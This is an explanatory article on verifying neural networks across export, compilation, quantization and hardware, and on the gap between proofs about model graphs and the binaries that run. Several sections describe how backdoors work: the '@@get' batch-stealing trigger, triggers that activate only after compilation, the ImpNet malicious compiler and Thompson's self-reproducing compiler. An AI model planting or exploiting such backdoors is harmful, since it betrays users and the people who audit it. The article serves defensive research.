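# Linking verified AI models to the binaries and hardware that run them

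## From a checked model graph to a running chip

A trained neural network goes through a chain of programs before a chip can run it. Developers usually build and train the network in a framework such as PyTorch, then export it as a model graph, which lists operations on arrays of numbers and the connections that carry results from one operation to another. Compilers turn the graph into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a processor executes. Other tools turn the graph into a circuit for an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuit the owner sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file called a bitstream.

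Researchers can prove that a network has some property, for instance that no small change to a particular photograph will alter its classification. These proofs are nearly always about the graph, but the chip runs the binary or the bitstream, which the proof doesn't cover unless something links it back to the graph. The tools that turn the graph into a binary or bitstream have bugs. They also give an attacker somewhere to put a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen.

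### What a proof about a graph covers

Much of this work concerns robustness, the requirement that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as a formula. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if

∀x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small constants and the double bars measure distance. The "for all x" separates this from testing, since it takes in infinitely many inputs that appear in no data set. A verifier, the program that does the proving, searches for a counterexample: an input within ε of x̂ whose output moves by more than δ. It finds one, or establishes that none exists, or runs out of time.

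A single neuron, such as y = ReLU(0.5·x1 − 0.25·x2 + 0.1), is small enough to verify by hand. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so the output at the input (1, 1) is 0.35. If each input can change by at most ε = 0.1, the sum inside the ReLU changes most when x1 and x2 each move by 0.1 in opposite directions, which changes it by 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output also changes by at most 0.075, and the neuron is robust at (1, 1) with δ = 0.075.

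Servers often process requests from several users together in one batch, and each user's answer should depend only on that user's input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that can prove this for graphs in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format that most verifiers also read. The checker numbers the users and gives every value in the graph two labels, the lowest and highest user numbers among the inputs that might have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the result takes the smaller of the low labels and the larger of the high ones. If both labels on an output equal the number of the user who receives it, no other user's input has influenced it. If the labels differ, data from another user may have reached it. Each value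 needs only two labels however many users share the batch, so the checker runs quickly, taking under 30 minutes on even the most complex models.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks and found leaks in 269. It reached no verdict on the other 1,050. A verdict was possible only if a file had fixed array sizes, used batching, and contained only operations for which the checker has a rule. Each proof holds for one set of input sizes, so the researchers advise checking every deployed variant, in case a backdoor activates only at another size.

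### One neuron on its way to the hardware

The first translation is the export. The framework's developers, or a third party who converts models, supply the exporter, which turns the neuron into three operations: multiply the inputs by the weights (0.5, −0.25), add 0.1, and apply ReLU. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers work on this exported version, f*, and not on the trained network f. ONNX also lacks a formal definition of what its operations mean. At the time of their paper, the ONNX documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence, saying roughly that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For details of several other operations, it referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow.

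A neural network compiler then rewrites the graph in a series of lowerings, steps that each bring the program closer to the hardware. The compiler typically comes from a chip maker, a cloud company or an open-source project. For the neuron, it would probably merge the three operations into one so that the chip does not have to store intermediate results. The merged operation is mathematically equivalent, but the last digits of its result can differ because computers use floating-point numbers of limited precision.

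Many deployments then round the numbers to small integers, which saves memory and time. The compiler may do this, or the model's publisher may have done it already. Suppose the tool stores weights as whole multiples of 0.5/127. Then 0.5 becomes 127, and −0.25 becomes −64, rounded from −63.5. With inputs in units of 0.01, the constant 0.1 becomes 2540. At (1, 1) the rounded neuron computes 127·100 − 64·100 + 2540 = 8840, which stands for 0.348, close to the original graph's 0.35. However, the worst-case change for ε = 0.1 is now (127 + 64)·10 = 1910 units, or 0.0752, which slightly exceeds the proven bound of 0.075. The theorem therefore holds for the original graph but not for the rounded one that the chip will run. Verifying the rounded graph would have exposed the problem, so it matters where in the chain somebody runs the verifier.

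Rounding can also make one user's answer depend on another user's input. The ONNX operation DynamicQuantizeLinear recalculates its units for each batch from the smallest and largest values in it. A user who sends (1, 1) alone gets 0.35 from the neuron. If someone else in the batch sends the value 100, the units grow to 100/255, each 1 rounds to three units (about 1.18), and the first user's answer becomes 0.39. Küchler and colleagues traced the leaks they found in their scan to this operation. They think the leak would be hard to exploit, and it seems to be unintentional.

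For each operation that remains, the compiler picks or generates a kernel, a small program that carries out the operation on a GPU or another accelerator. The neuron's kernel loads two integers, multiplies each by its weight, adds the products and 2540, and writes zero if the sum is negative. Chip makers write many kernels and ship them in libraries. Another compiler, usually the chip maker's own on GPUs, turns the kernel into machine instructions, and a linker assembles the binary. Some GPU drivers perform the last translation only when the program starts. The final instructions then exist only on the user's machine, which makes them hard to inspect beforehand.

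On an FPGA, the steps after rounding are different. One tool describes the neuron as a circuit, and a synthesis tool turns that description into a netlist, a list of gates or cells and the wires between them. The netlist may look nothing like the formula. Multiplying by 64 in binary shifts the digits six places and needs no gates, and 127·x is 128·x − x, so a good synthesis tool might build the neuron without a multiplier. Another program then assigns every cell and wire to a place on the chip, and a final one writes the bitstream. The FPGA's manufacturer generally supplies these last two programs.

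### Three questions about the file at the end

Suppose someone has a proof about the neuron's graph and a machine claimed to run the neuron. Three things could be in doubt, and discussions of AI supply chains often don't distinguish between them.

Compiler researchers use the term semantic preservation to mean that compiled code does only what its source permits. They can prove this once for a whole compiler, or check it after each run by comparing that run's output with its input, which is called translation validation. The rounded neuron fails a strict version of semantic preservation. Neural networks also pose a difficulty of their own, because a proof that two programs mean the same thing requires both to have a definite meaning, and an ONNX graph has one only after somebody has specified what its operations do.

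A cryptographic hash is the main tool for confirming that a file is the one somebody checked. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. A digital signature links the file to a person or an organisation. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A build record, also called provenance, is a signed statement of which inputs and tools produced the file.

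None of this shows what a binary does. Two binaries that behave identically have different hashes if they contain different dates. A binary with a backdoor still has a valid hash, and its supplier can sign it.

Is the machine running this file? A correct and properly signed binary can sit on a disk while the processor runs something else. The proposed way to check is attestation, in which the machine reports a hash of what it has loaded, signed with a key held in its hardware. A remote user can then compare this hash with the expected one. The comparison is only as useful as the reasons for expecting a particular hash, so attestation depends on answers to the other two questions.

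In security engineering, the trusted computing base is everything that must be correct and free of malicious behavior for a guarantee to hold. For the neuron's robustness proof on a GPU, it contains the verifier, the exporter, the graph compiler, the rounding tool, the kernel library, the GPU compiler and driver, and the chip. Checking the graph compiler's output against its input would remove the compiler from this list but add the checking program. This is a gain if the checking program is smaller than the compiler or more people have examined it.

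### Whom to distrust

How much of this apparatus anyone needs depends on what they fear.

The mildest assumption is that every tool is honest and some have bugs. Bugs have no target, and ordinary testing finds many of them.

Küchler and colleagues assume that a malicious supplier delivers a model graph with a backdoor already inside, while the compiler and the server work properly. Before developing a defence, they demonstrated the attack by adding a handful of operations to a language model's graph, so that an attacker who begins a prompt with "@@get" receives the answer meant for another user in the same batch. The added operations sum some of the numbers that the model's first layer stores about the prompt and compare the sum with a constant. If the two match, the graph copies memory from the wrong place in the batch. A variant that steers the model instead of copying its output made Gemma-2B-IT,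 a small Google model, repeat the victim's prompt in 88% of trials, compared with 8% without the backdoor. The researchers think the main risk comes from third parties who convert models to other formats or host altered versions on public sites. Because the backdoor is in the graph, checking the graph is a sensible defence.

A malicious tool supplier can make the exporter, compiler or bitstream generator add a backdoor after the graph has passed every check. Küchler and colleagues mention compilation as one way their attack could enter a model. Their checker would miss a backdoor added that way, because it reads the ONNX graph and depends on the compiler to translate it faithfully. A defender needs a way to compare the tools' output with the graph, or a second set of tools that the same attacker does not control.

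Finally, a malicious chip maker can build in a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that misbehaves under some condition. Even a flawless binary gives no protection against this. Attestation also becomes less trustworthy, because the same company put the signing key into the chip.

### The proposal to link graph, binary and bitstream

In their survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) of the Alan Turing Institute call for toolchains that "cryptographically link a verified source graph to emitted binaries and hardware bitstreams". They propose this as a research direction and did not build such a toolchain. They add that "even partial formal checks retain value when supply chains are otherwise trusted".

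The word "cryptographically" overstates what cryptography can do here. A signed record can establish that a certain party vouches for a certain graph as the input and a certain binary as the output, but the signature would be just as valid if the graph were clean and the binary backdoored. Evidence that the binary does what the graph specifies has to come from another source, and the survey's list of ingredients includes something for that purpose.

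The first ingredient is reproducible and signed builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same inputs gets the same file, bit for bit, so outsiders can rebuild a binary and compare hashes. Childress and colleagues recommend "Bazel's --reproducible flag" for this, referring to a widely used open-source build tool. Bazel's *Commands and Options* manual lists no flag of that name among its build options, and neither does the 2024 version. Bazel's documentation instead describes hermetic building, in which the tool downloads fixed versions of compilers and libraries and isolates the build from whatever else is installed on the host machine. To test the result, developers run each step twice, or on two machines, and compare the hashes of the files. Hashes often differ because of timestamps, build numbers or system programs that vary between computers. Bazel can itself "stamp"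 a binary with information such as the build time and machine name, which a reproducible release would have to leave out or fix in advance.

Reproducible builds also don't protect against a malicious compiler, because everyone who rebuilds with it gets the same malicious file. The survey acknowledges this limit and adds diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds the compiler through a second, independent one and compares the results.

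Their second ingredient concerns meaning. Each lowering step would carry a machine-checkable proof, as in proof-carrying code, where a supplier ships a proof with the program and the recipient runs a small program to check it. According to the survey, the proof should show "that no new control-flow edges reach the backdoor label set", meaning that the step has added no new jump or branch to code on a list of suspect places. This is much weaker than semantic preservation. Someone must already know what belongs on the list, and a backdoor need not involve a branch, as with the one Küchler and colleagues built, which works by arithmetic and copying.

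The Batch Isolation Checker analyses the ONNX graph before deployment, and Küchler and colleagues list the extension to compilation as future work. The survey is therefore wrong when it states elsewhere that the checker attaches a short proof "to each lowering pass". Its section on future directions correctly presents the combination of the checker and per-pass proofs as work still to be done. The survey also discusses the 269 leaking models under compiler-based backdoors, although the leaks were caused by the design of a standard operation and involved no compiler tampering.

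For FPGAs, Childress and colleagues suggest attesting the bitstream and monitoring the chip while it runs. Designers would divide the chip into approved regions, and guards would check for unauthorised activity using hashes or physical side channels such as power consumption. A matching hash would show that the chip had loaded the expected bitstream, but not whether the program that generated the bitstream had added a circuit that was not in the design.

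The most ambitious part is a joint model of software and hardware. It would encode the neural graph and the accelerator's netlist as one set of logical constraints, and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether such constraints have a solution, would prove the two equivalent. If this worked, it would show that the circuit preserves the graph's meaning, and the compilers in between could be removed from the trusted computing base. The weakness is scale. According to the same survey, existing verifiers time out or become too imprecise beyond roughly ten million parameters. The language models of 2025 had billions, and the joint model would also have to handle the netlist.

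They name other obstacles with some frankness. Audits stop at the high-level graph and rarely look at the lowered code, where a single merged operation can hide a trigger. A later rewrite can invalidate a proof about the source. Bitstream formats are proprietary, so a defender cannot easily tell which part of the file configures which part of the circuit, let alone prove that nothing extra is there. (The survey extends this complaint to ASICs, chips made for one purpose, but their circuits are fixed at manufacture and have no bitstream; the corresponding worry is about the factory.)

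Some of the difficulties are institutional. Childress and colleagues found no common standard across industries that requires signing or reproducible builds for neural-network tools, and when hidden logic is found, it is unclear whether the model's supplier, the compiler's vendor or the maintainer of a library is liable. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires documentation of risks but not attestation that a model's structure is intact. Their roadmap includes wider use of reproducible builds and signing among its short-term goals, and integrating compilers, bitstreams and machine-learning frameworks among its long-term ones.

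## Unmodified compilers that change what a network does

A compiler can change a network's answers even if it has no bugs and nobody has tampered with it. Most networks compute in floating point, a number format that rounds every result to a fixed number of significant digits. This rounding means a sum can depend on the order of its additions. Compilers often reorder additions because a chip with thousands of arithmetic units finishes a long sum sooner if it adds up several parts at once and then combines them.

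### One sum in two orders

Double precision, the 64-bit floating-point format, keeps 53 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that only every second one. The number 2^53 + 1 therefore has no exact representation, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 2^53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show what order does to the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53:

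(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 2^53 − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Both calculations follow the floating-point standard, but only the second matches ordinary arithmetic. Precision can also change the result. Single precision (32-bit) keeps 24 binary digits, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

The model graph doesn't determine which answer is right, because a matrix multiplication in an ONNX graph represents many sums and the graph doesn't specify their order. A compiler that picks either order therefore satisfies semantic preservation. Both orders would also pass a proof of equivalence over the real numbers, the usual kind for neural network compilers.

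### Sound for which network?

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven holds. Szász and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't specify which network the property must hold for. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its verdicts hold for the network computed with exact real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for the values the deployed program produces, which may vary between runs.

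Many verifiers get theoretical soundness from interval arithmetic. They replace each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact value stays between them. Szász and colleagues prove that the deployed value can still fall outside these bounds, as the sum above shows. A verifier that computes it in the second order gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer, but a deployed program that computes it in the first order gets 0. If the verifier had followed the program's order, it would have widened 2^53 + 1 to [2^53, 2^53 + 2] and ended with [0, 2], which contains both answers.

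Interval bounds are practically sound if they follow the order of operations and the precision used in deployment. But the order can be hard to find out, because it depends on the chip, the kernel library and often the array sizes, and the vendor of a closed library doesn't have to publish it. Trying every order is infeasible, since there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers.

To test existing verifiers, the researchers built networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and that react to features of their environment, such as the order of additions or the precision of the numbers. Accuracy was 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the environment. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the lower figure means the network was systematically wrong. The researchers then ran several well-known verifiers on 100 MNIST images, and every verifier missed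 the problem in two of the networks, Precision and Order3. The problem in Order3 did not appear in any of the eight environments tested, so missing it matters only if some other environment triggers it. Missing the problem in Precision is a more practical concern, because developers routinely switch between 64-bit and 32-bit numbers.

Jia and Rinard (2020) had already demonstrated the underlying problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, where they found inputs that contradicted the verdicts of two verifiers. It remained unclear whether the problem matters for networks that nobody has rigged.

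*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) has the best evidence on that. Murray examined a formally verified certifier from earlier work with two colleagues. The certifier calculates in exact fractions, so all the rounding happens in the network. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. At the sizes people care about, Murray's search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbour.

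Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher. The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic is therefore close to harmless in 32-bit networks like these for someone worried only about honest mistakes, but someone who downloads weights from a stranger has more reason to worry.

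Many verification algorithms still ignore the gap by implicitly assuming real arithmetic, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. To decide whether a counterexample was valid, the competition's organisers ran it in one fixed environment, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 (a program that executes ONNX graphs) on a CPU. If the output met the specification only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the organisers didn't count the result against tools that had reached the opposite verdict. They acknowledge that in such borderline cases any notion of validity depends on the implementation.

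### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, start from the compiler instead of the verifier. They write M for the original classifier and C for the compiled one, and define three kinds of equivalence:

- Strict equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every input x. All the scores match exactly.
- Decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every input x. The scores may differ, but the class with the highest score is the same.
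- Observed equivalence: the highest-scoring class is the same for every input in some finite sample.

Researchers tested three official compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU, using three image classifiers and 100 test images for each. Compilation always changed some of the scores, by at most about one part in a million, but never changed the predicted class. The compilers therefore failed strict equivalence but passed observed equivalence in every test.

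One way compilers change a network's output is by merging operations. In a small example, TVM replaced ((0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1·x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but computing the second involves fewer rounding steps.

A sample of 100 images is weak evidence of decision equivalence. If compilation changed the class for 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs would still show no change about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. This calculation comes from *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a statistical check that falls between observed and decision equivalence. The user chooses a distribution of inputs and a tolerable rate of disagreement. The program draws inputs one at a time, runs both versions of the network on each, and stops once it can accept or reject with a fixed limit on the chance of error. If there isn't enough evidence to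 do either, it gives no verdict.

Li and colleagues applied the check to small random changes around given inputs, with a tolerance of one disagreement in a thousand. Across 840 combinations of an input and a compiler (PyTorch's TorchInductor or Nvidia's TensorRT), it accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. These results are good evidence about accidents but weak evidence against an attacker, because random changes to a photograph will practically never produce the pattern the attacker has chosen, and the guarantee covers only the distribution the user picked.

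### A trigger that works only after compilation

Chen and colleagues' paper is mainly about that attacker. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model on a public site. A developer downloads it, tests it, finds nothing wrong, and compiles it with an official compiler for deployment. The compiled model then responds to a trigger, a small patch in the corner of an image, that had no effect on the original. The compiler itself is unmodified, unlike in the attacks described in the next section.

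The researchers tested this on all 36 combinations of six image classifiers, the same three compilers and the same two hardware platforms. Before compilation, the patch produced the attacker's chosen class about as often as chance, roughly 10% of the time with ten classes and under 2% with a hundred or more. Four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the patch worked 100% of the time in 20 of the combinations and at least 96.64% of the time in the rest, although the paper's abstract gives the success rate as 100%. On images without the patch, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time.

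The attack lowers accuracy by up to about three percentage points compared with a clean model. A developer who has only the attacker's copy can't detect the loss because they have no clean model to compare it with.

Testing a model after compiling it helps only if the tester uses the same compiler and the same kind of chip as the deployment. The researchers made one version that responded to the trigger 99.79% of the time when compiled for the GPU with PyTorch's compiler, but only at chance level in the other five settings. Compilation also tends to remove the means of calculating gradients, which some backdoor detectors need.

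Fine-tuning (training the model a little further) weakened the backdoor without removing it. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 24% in one ten-class model and 18% in another, compared with about 10% expected from a clean model.

The researchers also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They took the 100 most downloaded models from Hugging Face and compiled them, unchanged, with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. For each model they searched for images on which the two highest scores nearly tied, so that a tiny numerical change could swap them. They replaced as many pixel values as possible with random ones, provided the prediction still flipped at least 80% of the time, and called the remaining pixels a natural trigger. They found natural triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

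This result shows that these 31 models are not decision equivalent after compilation, but it is easy to overrate. The images sit on the border between two classes, where the original model scored both almost equally, and the researchers acknowledge that the remaining triggers are large. The planted triggers are far more worrying because a small patch pushed almost any image into a class the attacker had chosen in advance.

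The problem seems to extend beyond image classifiers and compilers. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) treats differences between chips as a possible trigger. *FloatDoor* (2026) and *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) examine the same concern in language models, with the platform and the optimisation settings as the triggering conditions.

### Quantization changes the network on purpose

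Quantization, the rounding of a network's numbers to small integers, changes the function deliberately, and by much more than the side effects described so far. The output of the neuron in the previous section went from 0.35 to 0.348 at the input (1, 1), a change thousands of times larger than the ones Chen and colleagues measured in compiled models. No definition of strict equivalence could or should accept that change. The quantized network is a different network, so it is the one to verify. Testing only the original can also miss an attack, since Chen and colleagues cite several earlier studies of models whose backdoors appear only after quantization.

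One benefit of quantization is that the order of addition doesn't change the result, because integer addition is exact as long as the numbers fit in their storage. The quantized neuron's 12700 − 6400 + 2540 comes to 8840 in whatever order a chip adds the terms. The same holds for fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as integers with an agreed position for the binary point. Rounding then happens only where the program rescales a number, usually after a multiplication. Many deployments lose part of this benefit by converting back to floating point between layers.

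The drawback is that quantized networks are difficult to verify. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) note in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so no method is likely to solve every large case in a reasonable time. The end of this section describes their proposed way around this.

### Fixing the order of operations

A network's operations can run in many orders, and one solution is to allow only one. This has become a practical goal for language models, mainly because developers want to reproduce results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that Nvidia GPUs give bit-identical outputs when the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels and division of work between chips are all fixed. Changing the batch size can still alter the outputs.

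Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified changes in batch size as the main cause of differing outputs in September 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company showed that kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and wrote "batch-invariant" kernels that always use the same order. With these kernels, a model gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but took about 61.5% longer.

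Batch size also affects the isolation between users that Küchler and colleagues' checker proves. The checker shows that no path in the graph leads from one user's input to another's answer, but on the chip, the presence of other users can still change the last digits of that answer by changing the order in which the kernel adds numbers.

Later papers differ on how much a fixed order slows computation. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output cut a server's throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) measured batch-invariant versions of three common operations as 2.12 to 5.61 times slower than standard ones, and avoids them by controlling the shape of each batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that add minimal overhead in both training and use. The slowdown seems to depend mostly on how much work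 goes into writing the kernels.

A setting called "deterministic" may also cover less than a user expects. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference as a property of the whole server. The same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state must produce bit-identical raw scores for each next token, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, in two configurations each. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every category of test. In one of them, the scores from generating text step by step matched the scores from reading the same text back in all at once in only 5 of 384 comparisons.

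Qin and colleagues then built their own server, Vosti, and proved it deterministic. The proof shows that scheduling and stored intermediate results don't affect the scores, and that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given input, whatever surrounds it. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' default modes.

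Determinism alone does not prevent the attack by Chen and colleagues, because a compiled network with a backdoor can be deterministic and respond to its trigger every time. Qin and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require correct outputs, and their proof assumes that the compiler that turns the kernels into machine instructions is correct. Determinism gives a verifier a single function to analyse instead of many, but someone still has to do the analysis.

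### Leaving room for error in the proof

The alternative is to leave the order open and prove a property that holds despite any small error. For inputs within 0.1 of (1, 1), the exact neuron's output changes by at most 0.075. For inputs in whole hundredths in that region, the quantized neuron differs from the exact one by at most about 0.0022. Two outputs of the quantized neuron can therefore differ by at most about 0.0794, which is 0.075 for the change in input plus 0.0022 for the quantization error at each input. Checking the quantized neuron directly gave a tighter limit, 0.0752, but the looser one holds for every implementation that stays within 0.0022 of the exact neuron, no matter who compiled it.

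Murray's certifier for floating-point networks uses the same three steps. It certifies an input if, for every competing class,

m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where m is the lead of the winning class's score, ε is the largest allowed change to the input, and L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the input changes. E₁ and E₂ limit the rounding error at the input itself and at any point within ε of it. The limits on rounding error hold for any order of addition, so nobody has to know which order the kernel uses. The certifier rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier experiments, including those of the altered networks.

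On five of six networks, allowing for rounding lowered the share of certified inputs by about 0.2 to 6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though extra measurements in higher precision raised it to 33.0%. In 16-bit floating point, a common format for large models, the method certified no inputs. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory also leaves out merged operations and hardware-specific kernels, which make up much of what a neural network compiler produces.

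A more literal approach is to translate the network into C code and give it to a program verifier that handles floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such verifiers on 912 problems. ESBMC, in its basic configuration, solved 162 with no wrong answers and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but gave the wrong answer on another 121.

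Teuber and colleagues go furthest towards the hardware. They work with networks that control vehicles, and they choose the permitted error before any code exists. In their introductory example, a robot at distance p from a wall picks a speed v for the next T seconds and must not hit the wall. If the robot can only move forwards, it is safe as long as p − T·v ≥ 0. But at the wall, the only safe speed is exactly zero, and the slightest error causes a collision. Greater precision cannot solve this, so the rules have to change, for instance by letting the robot back away.

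The method first checks that the control rules leave room for error. The researchers treat this as a game between a player who picks safe actions and an opponent who disturbs them. Next, a verifier for real-valued networks proves that the network stays safe even if its output is off by up to a chosen amount δ. Finally, the tool Daisy generates fixed-point code whose error is provably no larger than δ. For the robot, proving safety with δ = 0.25 allowed the code to use numbers of at most 17 bits instead of 32 and cut the running time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

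They also applied it to adaptive cruise control and to a system that warns aircraft of collisions. An earlier safety proof for the cruise control depended on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so they had to revise the rules. Allowing for error increased the verification time for the cruise control network from about 2 minutes to 9, and generating the code took another hour and a half. The largest network had only about 12,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model. For networks of this size, the proof carries over from the ideal network to the fixed-point C++ code. A commercial tool then translates the code into a circuit for an FPGA, and that tool remains in the trusted computing base.

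## Malicious compilers and rebuilding with a second compiler

A compiler can add a backdoor to a program that appears in neither the program's source code nor the compiler's. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to do this with the Unix C compiler.

### A backdoor that no source code contains

Thompson first changed the compiler's source to make it recognise the Unix login program and have that program accept a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted the change. Thompson therefore added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the compiler binary it produced. After compiling the altered source once and installing the result, Thompson could restore the original source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed binary got a new compiler that still contained both changes.

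Compilers also carry information forward like this for innocent reasons. In C, the characters \v stand for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. A C compiler's source doesn't need to contain the number 11, because it can define \v by using \v. Somebody had to write 11 in an earlier version, and each compiler binary has passed the number on to the next.

Thompson built a working version of the malicious compiler but never released it. A bug made it grow by one byte at every recompilation, as Wheeler reports in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Other people noticed the growth, though Thompson isn't sure they ever worked out the cause. In 2015, real attackers succeeded with less effort by persuading developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps. The counterfeit didn't have to reproduce itself,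 and by one estimate it added malicious code to more than 4,000 iOS apps.

### ImpNet

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a malicious compiler for neural networks by modifying TVM. They considered three ways such an attack could reach a victim. A supplier could offer a compiled model, distribute the compiler as a binary, or contribute a new optimisation to an open-source compiler.

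The modified compiler adds operations to the graph that check the input for a trigger and, if it is present, replace the network's answer with one the attacker has chosen. The trigger was a particular spacing between repeated words such as "and" in text, and a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in images. The attack worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Most defences against backdoors examine the training data, the weights or the architecture, so they miss ImpNet's backdoor, which the compiler inserts later. Other defences test the finished model from outside, but a tester is very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. Compilers can also be tested by rewriting a program without changing its meaning and checking that the output stays the same. This test misses ImpNet's backdoor because none of the test inputs contains the trigger. A signature doesn't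 help either if the signer used a compromised compiler.

Clifford and colleagues reached these conclusions by reasoning about how each defence works, and the reasoning seems right for defences that never look at the compiled program. But the text trigger is weaker than the image trigger because it has fewer possible patterns. The image patch has 2^300, far too many to try. The text example used seven gaps of up to nine words each, which gives 9^7, or about 4.8 million. A defender who knew the scheme and could classify 1,000 texts a second could try them all in about 80 minutes.

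Finding the backdoor in the binary is possible but hard. Clifford and colleagues decompiled an infected copy of BERT, a Google language model. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function in a program several times that size. The program's top-level control flow had not changed, and the backdoor used multiplication instead of a branch to select the true or false answer. Childress and colleagues propose proving that no new jump or branch leads to suspect code. Such a proof might therefore miss this backdoor unless the proof also covered the three added function calls.

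Running the model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input, would probably expose this trigger, since the noise would destroy it and the two answers would differ. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.

The later attack by Chen and colleagues, which needs no malicious compiler, also worked with Nvidia's TensorRT and with IREE, an open-source compiler. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on BERT and a related language model, RoBERTa.

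It is unclear how often such attacks happen in practice. Childress and colleagues cite a scanner from the security company Protect AI that raised 352,000 findings in 51,700 public models. In their introduction, they present all of these as signs of backdoors in the graph, but they later describe them more broadly as unsafe or suspicious. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the suspected backdoors can be triggered.

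### Rebuilding and comparing

An obvious way to check a compiled file is to build it again somewhere else and compare the results. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) mentions a case where this would have helped. Attackers hijacked the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the published files. An independent rebuild from the project's source would have produced files without the miner.

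The comparison is simple only if the build is reproducible. Running build jobs in parallel can prevent this, as can timestamps and differences between machines. If a tool stores the jobs' results in the order they finish, that order can change from one build to the next.

Automatic tuning in neural network compilers is another obstacle to reproducing a build. The compiler generates many versions of a kernel, times each one on the build machine and keeps the fastest. Timings vary with the chip's temperature and the machine's other work, so the choice between two versions of about equal speed can change from one build to the next. If a network has 50 operations and the tuner independently repeats its earlier choice for each one 90% of the time, a rebuild would match all 50 choices only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Different kernels can also change the network's outputs slightly.

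The publisher can solve this by saving the tuner's choices in a file and treating that file as a build input. Whoever rebuilds the network then skips the timing. The file carries some risk, however, because an attacker who can edit it can influence how the compiler arranges the arithmetic, and Chen and colleagues' backdoor depends on that arrangement.

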